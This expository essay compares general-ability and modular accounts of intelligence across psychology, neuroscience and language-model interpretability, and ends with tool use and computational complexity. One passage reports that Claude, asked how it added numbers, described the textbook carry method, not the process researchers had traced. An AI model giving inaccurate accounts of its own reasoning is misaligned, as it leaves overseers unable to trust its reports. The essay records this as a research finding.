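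Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with strength 0.2. A child with a limit of 10 for both ends up at 12.5 in both. A child with a limit of 20 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning ends up at about 22.9 and 14.6. The second child reasons better because of a larger vocabulary, even though both children have the same limit for reasoning. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across many children, the final levels correlate at about 0.38.

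When every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model gives exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the model requires only weak links between abilities, which fits the finding that improving one ability usually does little to improve others. Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable at about age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the model does not predict the weak early correlations he expected.

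### Overlapping attention processes

Thomson never specified what his elements were. In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which identifies some of them as processes of attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. People use these processes in many tests, but no single process is necessary for every question. Other processes deal with particular material, such as words or shapes.

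Under this theory, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle has a spatial part and an attention part, and someone has a 90 per cent chance of managing the first but only a 30 per cent chance of managing the second. Their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. Weak attention therefore lowers people's scores on many different tests.

Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 uncorrelated processes: 50 each for attention, verbal reasoning, spatial reasoning and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). A verbal or spatial question used about 6 attention processes and 14 verbal or spatial ones, while a fluid reasoning question used about 14 attention processes and 6 fluid reasoning ones. Scores on nine simulated tests fitted a model with g at the top, although the simulation included no general ability. Three simulated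 measures of attention each accounted for about 16 per cent of the variance in g.

Real data did not match the simulation. In three existing datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people, only one measure of attention helped to predict g once the others were taken into account. Conway and colleagues mainly blame the methods of the original studies. They may be right, because attention tasks often measure differences between people unreliably, but the theory's central prediction still lacks support.

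### Tests on growing children

The theories differ more in their predictions about how children change than in their predictions about correlations at one moment. In 2026 Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforced each other, as mutualism predicts. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a reanalysis based on simulated data, disputed the finding.

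In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) compared four studies of children in Greek-speaking schools. In one, covering ages 6 to 13, the pattern of correlations between tests stayed much the same over three yearly rounds, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training. The trained skills were much less closely linked within each child over time than across children.

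If g measured a single mechanism that drives all mental growth, a child's abilities should improve together more than they do. Demetriou and colleagues still believe a common reasoning mechanism underlies g. In their theory, different processes matter most at different ages, such as attention in early childhood.

Genetic evidence does not settle the question either. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* found that a shared factor accounted for an average of 46.8 per cent of the genetic variance in 12 tests. Genes could produce this result by affecting one general mechanism or many separate ones.

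### What brain damage can separate

If damage to one part of the brain removes one ability and spares the rest, that ability probably depends on specialised machinery. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who had great difficulty recognising familiar faces after brain damage but recognised objects very well. He could also identify upside-down faces as quickly and accurately as other people, so he seems to have lost a process that works only on upright faces.

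In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, known as C.K., who recognised faces normally but had severe difficulty with objects. His case is evidence against the alternative explanation that faces are harder to tell apart than objects, so that mild damage to a general recognition system affects faces first.

The evidence is less clear for people who have had trouble with faces all their lives. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, gave ten such people difficult tests with drawings of objects. None showed a clear separation between face and object recognition, and those who were worst with faces tended to be worse with objects too. However, Fry, Wilmer and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia*, found that people with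 the condition performed normally with objects nobody had seen before, a result that differences in experience with familiar objects such as cars can't explain.

Language can also break down while other abilities survive. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people whose strokes had destroyed most of the brain's language areas. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and both had great difficulty matching sentences to pictures. Yet they were nearly as good as healthy people at judging whether an event in a picture was plausible. Healthy people's language areas are active during this task, but evidently the task doesn't require them.

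Harder reasoning may depend more on language. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients had to work out rules for sorting cards. About 70 per cent managed at least two of the six sorts, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension managed that many. Many patients whose main problem was grammar did well. People may need words to keep track of rules, or the strokes that severely impaired comprehension may also have damaged nearby areas that reasoning requires.

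### A network for difficult problems

The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that parts of the frontal and parietal lobes form a "multiple-demand" network, which becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. These include tests of working memory, attention switching and the suppression of habitual responses, according to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*. *Dynamic reorganization of task-related network interactions in post-stroke aphasia recovery* reports that the language areas also interact with this network, especially when a task is hard.

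Scans show only that the network is active, whereas brain damage can show that people need it. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* reports that patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lower IQs (a correlation of −0.53). The correlation was −0.39 without nine patients who had taken part in an earlier study. Damage to the default mode network, which is most active when people are resting or daydreaming, had no such effect. But the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict how well patients did on tasks designed to resemble everyday life.

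A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people. All took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right had a greater effect. This result supports the frontal part of Duncan's network but not the parietal part.

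Duncan proposes that the network divides a complex task into steps and assembles the operations each step needs. If so, it closely resembles the framework in the toolbox view, since it would control specialised parts such as the language areas. Neither scans nor lesions show how the network does this, so it could itself use one method or, as process overlap theory suggests, several.

### Is specialisation inherited or learned?

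The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks similar throughout. Most of it has six layers of cells, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation on different inputs. If he was right, the brain's specialised areas may all come from one learning method. But the similarity is only approximate. In the main visual area of primates, for example, cells are packed unusually densely.

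Experiments on newborn ferrets tested Mountcastle's idea. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, surgeons removed one of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye and cut the input to the brain's hearing pathway. Fibres from the eye then grew into that pathway, which carried their signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

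Sur's group also rewired one side of the brain in some ferrets and trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, showing the lights only to the normal side. When the researchers then showed lights to the rewired side, the animals treated them as lights, not sounds. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the normal visual route on that side, but not after they destroyed the auditory cortex too. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a 2023 review, argues that detecting a light is a simple task that auditory cortex might manage without becoming visual cortex. The experiment therefore shows that auditory cortex can use signals from the eye, but not that it can learn everything visual cortex does.

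Blind people put their visual cortex to other uses. *Using structural and functional brain imaging to uncover how the brain adapts* recounts that brain scans in the 1990s showed it becoming active when they read braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this activity in people who had been blind from an early age, and the readers made more mistakes, so the visual cortex was helping them to read.

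But the visual cortex of blind people keeps much of its usual layout. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to visible movement in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Another area, which normally responds to the sight of faces, becomes active when blind people feel a face. Visual experience cannot have created this layout, so inherited connections probably help determine which area does which job.

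Reading shows that a brain area can specialise in a task that is new to our species. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a brain area for it. Yet people who learn to read develop an area that responds strongly to written words, and it is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone.

Face recognition seems to depend on both inheritance and experience. Lifelong difficulty with faces affects about 2.5 per cent of people and is almost always hereditary, according to *Deficits in Long-Term Recognition Memory Reveal Dissociated Subtypes in Congenital Prosopagnosia*. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual brain areas for faces, though they did develop areas for hands, which they had seen often.

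The human brain therefore looks more like a general learner that acquires specialised methods than like a single undivided method or a fixed set of inherited tools. Inheritance seems to provide the rough layout and a shared control network, while much of the parts' specialisation comes from experience. This gives some support to the view that minds need specialised parts, but much less to the claim that evolution designed each part for its present job. The unified view may still be right about learning, because nobody yet knows whether the cortex learns to read, recognise faces and follow movement by one method or by several.

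## Do language models contain one general method or many learned tricks?

A language model does nearly all its learning by one method. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the model to predict the next one by making many small changes to its weights. Later training rewards good answers instead, but it also makes many small changes to the weights. The unified view is therefore largely right about how language models learn, though nobody knows whether the brain also learns everything by one method.

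The single-method view may be wrong about what language models learn, because a single training method could produce one general way of solving problems or thousands of narrow ones. Researchers have found many narrow procedures inside these models, along with shared components that let different procedures use the same information. These findings are a better fit for a general learner that acquires specialised methods than for a single undivided method.

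### The general factor in benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Factor analysis, which Spearman invented for mental tests, gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in people. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent in another dataset, where up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports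 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge.

Researchers disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found a single factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor, but it did not fully explain the correlation between some pairs of benchmarks. One such pair was MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, probably because both require accurate recall of knowledge.

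A general factor is a pattern in test scores, not a mechanism, in models as in people, and in models it has an obvious explanation other than a general method. Developers usually train larger models on more data about every subject, so all the scores can rise together even if the models learn each subject separately. Suppose each score is the sum of the model's scale and a separate skill, and scale accounts for three quarters of the variance in every score. If the skills are unrelated to scale and to each other, any two scores correlate at 0.75. Factor analysis then finds one factor with 75 per cent of the variance, the same share as in the study of 156 models.

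Comparing old models with new ones strengthens the pattern, because, as Epoch AI warns, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

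Epoch AI's analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half the variance in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at operating computers from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was among the lowest.

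Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that models' abilities depend on what developers train them to do. It finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, although training on that data could still improve performance elsewhere. A better test would be a benchmark of some unusual skill, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for it.

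### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general method, because a short algorithm can solve every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open models do short sums without writing out any steps.

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, many of which contain thousands of simple units called neurons. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of performance on sums that the model normally got right. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough.

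Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron activates when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the score of 158 a little, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable rule.

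The researchers tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Removing one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting level of 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other sums. Other rules also contributed to each answer, so accuracy did not collapse.

The neurons do more than memorise sums. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so there are 501,501 additions whose answers fall in that range, far too many for 3,200 neurons to handle one each. But the model makes mistakes that a correct algorithm would not. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

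Another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, has publicly available copies from different stages of training. Its rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier, more general method.

These results favour the toolbox view even within a single school subject. But people chose the categories of rules, and a neuron that seems to detect a range of answers may be part of a more regular calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe such a calculation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, explains that this shape combines a straight line with several circles, including one that repeats every 10 numbers and so tracks the last digit.

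On that circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°. The number 36 ends in 6, so it is at 6 × 36° = 216°, and 59 ends in 9, so it is at 9 × 36° = 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. A turn of 180° is five steps, so the answer ends in 5. The same method works on a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, where 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. The sum is 342°, or 95 steps.

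The two accounts may partly describe the same process, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be getting its input from the ten-step circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating patterns but think they are only part of the mechanism.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as about 92, and the other used the last digits. According to a review of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature (a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable) responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both paths.

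When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation matched the textbooks it was trained on but differed from the process the researchers had traced.

### Reusing the same parts

A narrow procedure can still be useful in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude worked out a journal's publication year from its volume number. This required addition, although the text did not present it as a sum.

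Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It reuses its method for adding numbers instead of using a separate rule for months.

Models also share concepts between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could then intervene in the model to change the operation from opposites to synonyms, change "small" to "hot", or change the language, each without affecting the other two. Changing the operation took an intervention of about the same strength in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

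One procedure for finding opposites works in every language tested, which is better evidence for a single general method than the arithmetic results are. But it is also consistent with a set of specialised tools, some of which have many uses.

### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

Some models are explicitly divided into parts. In a "mixture of experts", many layers contain several groups of neurons, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computing power because most of the model stays idle for any one token. If training naturally produced a specialist for each subject, we might expect one expert to handle biology, another law, and so on.

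Mixtral's developers looked for this pattern in their 2024 model, which has eight experts in each of these layers, and found little sign of it. The router sent text from biology and philosophy papers to the experts in similar proportions. Its choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it often sent the word "self" in computer code, or the spaces that indent a line, to the same expert. In 2022 Barret Zoph and colleagues found experts for punctuation and proper names in another model, but none for particular languages.

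OLMoE, another 2024 model, showed more specialisation by subject. Each layer has 64 experts and uses eight of them for each token. Its developers found that some experts handled far more scientific papers or computer code than others.

Mixtral's lack of subject specialists is not good evidence for a single general method. Engineers usually train the router to spread work evenly, which makes it less likely to send a whole subject to one expert. A specialised procedure could also use neurons in several experts. The arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B show that a model can develop specialised procedures without having experts.

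### A shared workspace

Specialised procedures can only work together if they can share their results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence that Claude has developed a shared workspace that makes this possible. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors and that people become conscious of information when a shared workspace broadcasts it to those processors. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

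They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. At each layer ℓ and position t in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers, h(ℓ, t), which later layers read and update. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t),

over 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, which determines the model's next word. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's word-scoring table gives a direction for each token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts picks out a general readiness to say the word, not just its role in one sentence.

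Usually only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity along these directions the J-space. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's internal activity but has a large effect on reasoning.

For example, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction became active, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, replacements like this produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

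Several procedures can use the same direction. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. They tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may poorly match how it represents numbers.

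Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When Claude is given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, it normally names Gabriel García Márquez. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish and answering questions about Spanish seem to rely on different processes.

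The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at each position, across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its translations and sonnets became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5's. Its scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, also fell below Haiku's, although Anthropic lists recall of simple facts among the abilities that survive. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the written text held the intermediate results.

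The J-space resembles the framework in the toolbox view because it gives different procedures a common format for exchanging results. The neurons in the next layer amplify its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some components mainly copy its contents from one position in the text to another. Because the J-space is made largely of words, it also resembles Carruthers's theory that language lets the mind's modules combine information.

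But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find separate specialised modules outside the J-space, and they do not know what causes information to enter it. The J-space may only hold information while some other process chooses the procedure. A single general method that kept its intermediate results in one place could produce many of the same findings.

At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assessed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but not of all the finer claims about its properties. When many procedures need the same concept, he expects them to share a format, much as programmers give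 parts of a program standard interfaces. A procedure that passes information to only one other may not use the shared format.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, found many similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace, but also important differences. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated cells with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of the model's processing. They were also struck that the J-space emerged from ordinary training without anyone designing it. This presumably happened because a shared format helps a model predict text.

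### Does training on one subject improve others?

If a model uses one method for everything, getting better at mathematics should also make it better at unrelated tasks. Researchers can test this by training copies of the same model on different material.

In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, trained small language models with and without computer code in the training data. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and on general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. Performance on code improved twelvefold, so most of the benefit was limited to code.

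That year, Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen found that models trained on more code were better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into a formal notation, but worse at some tests of grammar and knowledge of the world. In some of their experiments, code replaced ordinary text, so those models also had less chance to learn grammar and facts.

Training on mathematics gives mixed results too. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematical problems. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often became worse at other tasks, while those that learned by reinforcement, trying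 to solve the problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, improved on many other tasks.

The starting model and the subject were the same, so the way a model learns evidently affects how much its skills transfer. Imitation makes the model copy someone else's wording, which may overwrite abilities it already has, while reinforcement mostly strengthens those abilities.

How much a model gains from practice in other areas also depends on the subject. In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 92,000 problems from six areas. The model got better at mathematics, coding and science when it practised in other areas, but it improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only when it practised that particular kind of problem. The researchers suggested that the model's original training had already included a lot of mathematics,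 code and science, so practice in other areas could bring out what it had learned.

Another experiment from 2025 shows how much improvement can come from existing abilities. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The model could not have learned any mathematics from the random rewards, which seem to have made it rely more on a useful method it already had, such as writing code to work through a problem. Random rewards did not help models from other families in the same way.

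Transfer between subjects is weaker evidence for a single general method than it looks, because a model may improve in several subjects by learning to write out its steps or check its work more often. These habits are general, but they only help if the model also has the specialised knowledge each step requires.

### When narrow rules amount to a general method

A large enough collection of narrow rules can behave exactly like a general method on the problems researchers test. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics are enough for a model to reliably predict legal moves in a board game. They think arithmetic is different, because no set of heuristics is likely to work for every possible sum.

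However, the school method of addition also relies on a small set of cases. In each column, a person adds two digits and sometimes a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A model that had learned all 200 could add numbers of any length if it could also write down each digit and move on to the next column. It would be using a general procedure to apply narrow cases.

A model that adds numbers column by column must get every column right to reach the correct sum. If it gets each column right 99 per cent of the time, it will add two 100-digit numbers correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per column, it will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. A model that fails on long sums may therefore have the right method but carry it out imperfectly, so failure alone does not show that it has only learned tricks.

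The same question arises for whole subjects. Epoch AI thinks developers could, in principle, keep adding training data for every task customers want. The resulting model might look just as general as one with a single powerful method, but each improvement would need its own data and computing power.

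## How much of an AI system's generality comes from its tools?

A language model does not have to contain every method it uses, because it can pass a problem to another program. A model that adds with a collection of narrow rules can use a calculator instead, and one that schedules badly can use a constraint solver. These tools let a model solve much larger problems, but they are subject to the same complexity limits as any other program. The model still has to select the right tool, describe the problem correctly and detect wrong answers.

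### A tool call step by step

Suppose a bakery has one oven, which is free from 8 a.m. and holds one order at a time. The pies take one hour, cannot go in before 9 and must be out by 10. The bread takes two hours and must be out by noon. The cakes take three hours and must be out by 3 p.m. The baker asks an AI system for a schedule.

1. The model recognises a scheduling problem with strict limits.
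2. It reads the descriptions of its available tools and picks a constraint solver.
3. It translates the request. If p, b and c are the hours when the pies, bread and cakes go in, the limits include p ≥ 9, p + 1 ≤ 10 and b + 2 ≤ 12. Each pair of orders also needs a condition that keeps them apart, such as "p + 1 ≤ b or b + 2 ≤ p".
4. The harness, which is the program that connects the model to everything else, runs the solver and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The solver puts the pies in at 9, the bread at 10 and the cakes at 12.
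5. The model checks this schedule against the baker's request and reports it.

This is the only schedule that works, and it leaves the oven empty for the first hour. A model that failed to recognise the problem might answer directly and put the bread in at 8 because the oven is free, which would make the pies late.

The model could also pick a poor tool. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) compares solvers on a puzzle where the player tries to turn the whole board one colour in a limited number of moves. SAT solvers did much better than integer or constraint programming, although all three can express the puzzle.

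Mistakes in translation are harder to notice. If the model leaves out the condition that separates the pies from the bread, the solver may put the bread in at 8 and the pies in at 9, which correctly solves the problem it was given but not the intended one. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* compares writing such translations to building part of a compiler, because both require choosing the right abstractions and finding subtle errors.

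The solver may also run out of time. Scheduling one oven with ready times and deadlines is NP-hard, so a bakery with hundreds of orders could have a scheduling problem that no solver can finish in time.

A final check can catch many of these errors, but only if the model compares the schedule with the original request rather than with its own translation. A report that no schedule exists is harder to check. If the model wrote the cakes' deadline as 3 instead of 15, the solver would correctly report that the conditions conflict, and there would be no schedule to compare with the request.

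### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token can draw on the tokens before it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, although each step can involve many calculations at once.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, someone swaps the cups many times, and a model has to say where the ball is. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for every length of game without writing anything down. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place such models inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a polynomial number of gates, some of which can count their inputs.

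The cup game becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. This kind of intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it helps. If the input has n tokens and the model writes t more, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

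TIME(t) is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in roughly t steps. CoT(t) is the class of such problems that transformers can solve by writing roughly t tokens. The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the left side by making each written token record one step of a Turing machine. When the machine reads a memory cell, the transformer finds the cell's contents by searching back through its text for the latest step that changed that cell. The right side allows the square of the number of steps because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

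If the number of steps in a chain of thought can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve all the problems in P, and only those problems, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and a slightly modified transformer design. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

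Longer chains of thought always add some ability in theory. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, start from the known fact that Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds then give

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊊ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹),

where ⊊ means that the larger class contains something extra. So t⁹ tokens can solve problems that t tokens cannot. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps a smaller power of the input's length. They prove that even n^1.01 tokens can solve problems that no fixed multiple of n tokens can.

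### Why tools do not remove NP-hardness

If a chain of thought of polynomial length could solve an NP-complete problem, that problem would be in P, and P would equal NP. With no limit on the length of its chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, but it may have to write exponentially many tokens.

Adding tools does not change this, because a model and its tools together form a single algorithm, just as a collection of modules does.

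Speed matters in practice. A computer that does a billion steps a second is about ten million times faster than a model that writes 100 tokens a second. But each extra variable doubles the number of true/false assignments to search, and ten million is about 2²³, so the computer can handle only about 23 more variables in the same time. On structured formulas, clause learning helps far more than speed.

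Having several solvers does not remove the worst case either. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a program that breeds small formulas to be slow for several solvers at once. When it targeted three solvers, a fourth called march solved the two hardest formulas in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. This fits the toolbox view, since a new tool covered a weakness the others shared. But the researchers then bred formulas against four solvers of different kinds, including march, and some were hard for all four.

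### Language models on NP-hard problems

Without solvers, language models have failed on problem instances far too small for NP-hardness to matter. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave models 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. Yet near the threshold where random formulas are hardest, most models' accuracy fell to about 10 per cent.

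DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, scored higher in the hard region than the other models did on easy formulas. Its written reasoning resembled a search that made guesses, followed their consequences and backtracked after contradictions. It also made careless errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, and sometimes stopped before finishing the search.

R1 searched less systematically when the same kind of problem was presented as a menu, with each person's food preferences standing for a clause. It had trouble translating the menu into a formula. A solver would have helped with the search, but R1 would still have had to do the translation before calling it.

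Yes-or-no questions can make models look better than they are. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* therefore used pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and counted a success only if the model got both right. This gives no credit to a model that always answers "satisfiable", which would otherwise be right half the time. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, although only about 20 per cent of the larger runs finished. It still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, which can be solved in polynomial time.

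*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC; Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, with 25 NP-complete problems of adjustable difficulty. The researchers tested ten models on 12 of these, using 90 instances at each of ten levels. Accuracy generally fell to around 10 per cent or less at the top level. This drop shows little on its own, because the researchers had used models' scores to set the scale and defined level 10 as less than 10 per cent success.

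The ranking of models changed from problem to problem, so a model's skill at one NP-complete problem evidently does not always carry over to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved over half of the hardest instances of one problem, finding a short string that contains every string in a given set.

Yang and colleagues did not let models run tools. They noticed that R1 often made mistakes in long manual calculations when it could have written a program instead, and that some models began writing code on hard instances.

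*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) found that problems hard for a solver are not necessarily hard for a language model. The test used contradictory sets of parity (odd-or-even) equations. Some came from ladder-shaped graphs, where a clause-learning solver finds the contradiction easily, and others from highly connected graphs, where it needed up to 51 times as many conflicts. Formulas from both types of graph had nearly the same number of clauses per variable.

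| Model | Correct on formulas easy for the solver | Correct on formulas hard for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 4 | 22% | 53% |
| Mistral 3 | 47% | 30% |

Llama 3.3 was also right about every pigeonhole formula in its usual form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged, the model's accuracy fell to about 7 per cent. It had probably relied on some feature of the usual form instead of deducing why the formula could not be satisfied. Llama 4 got nearly all of both versions wrong, so its accuracy showed no similar drop.

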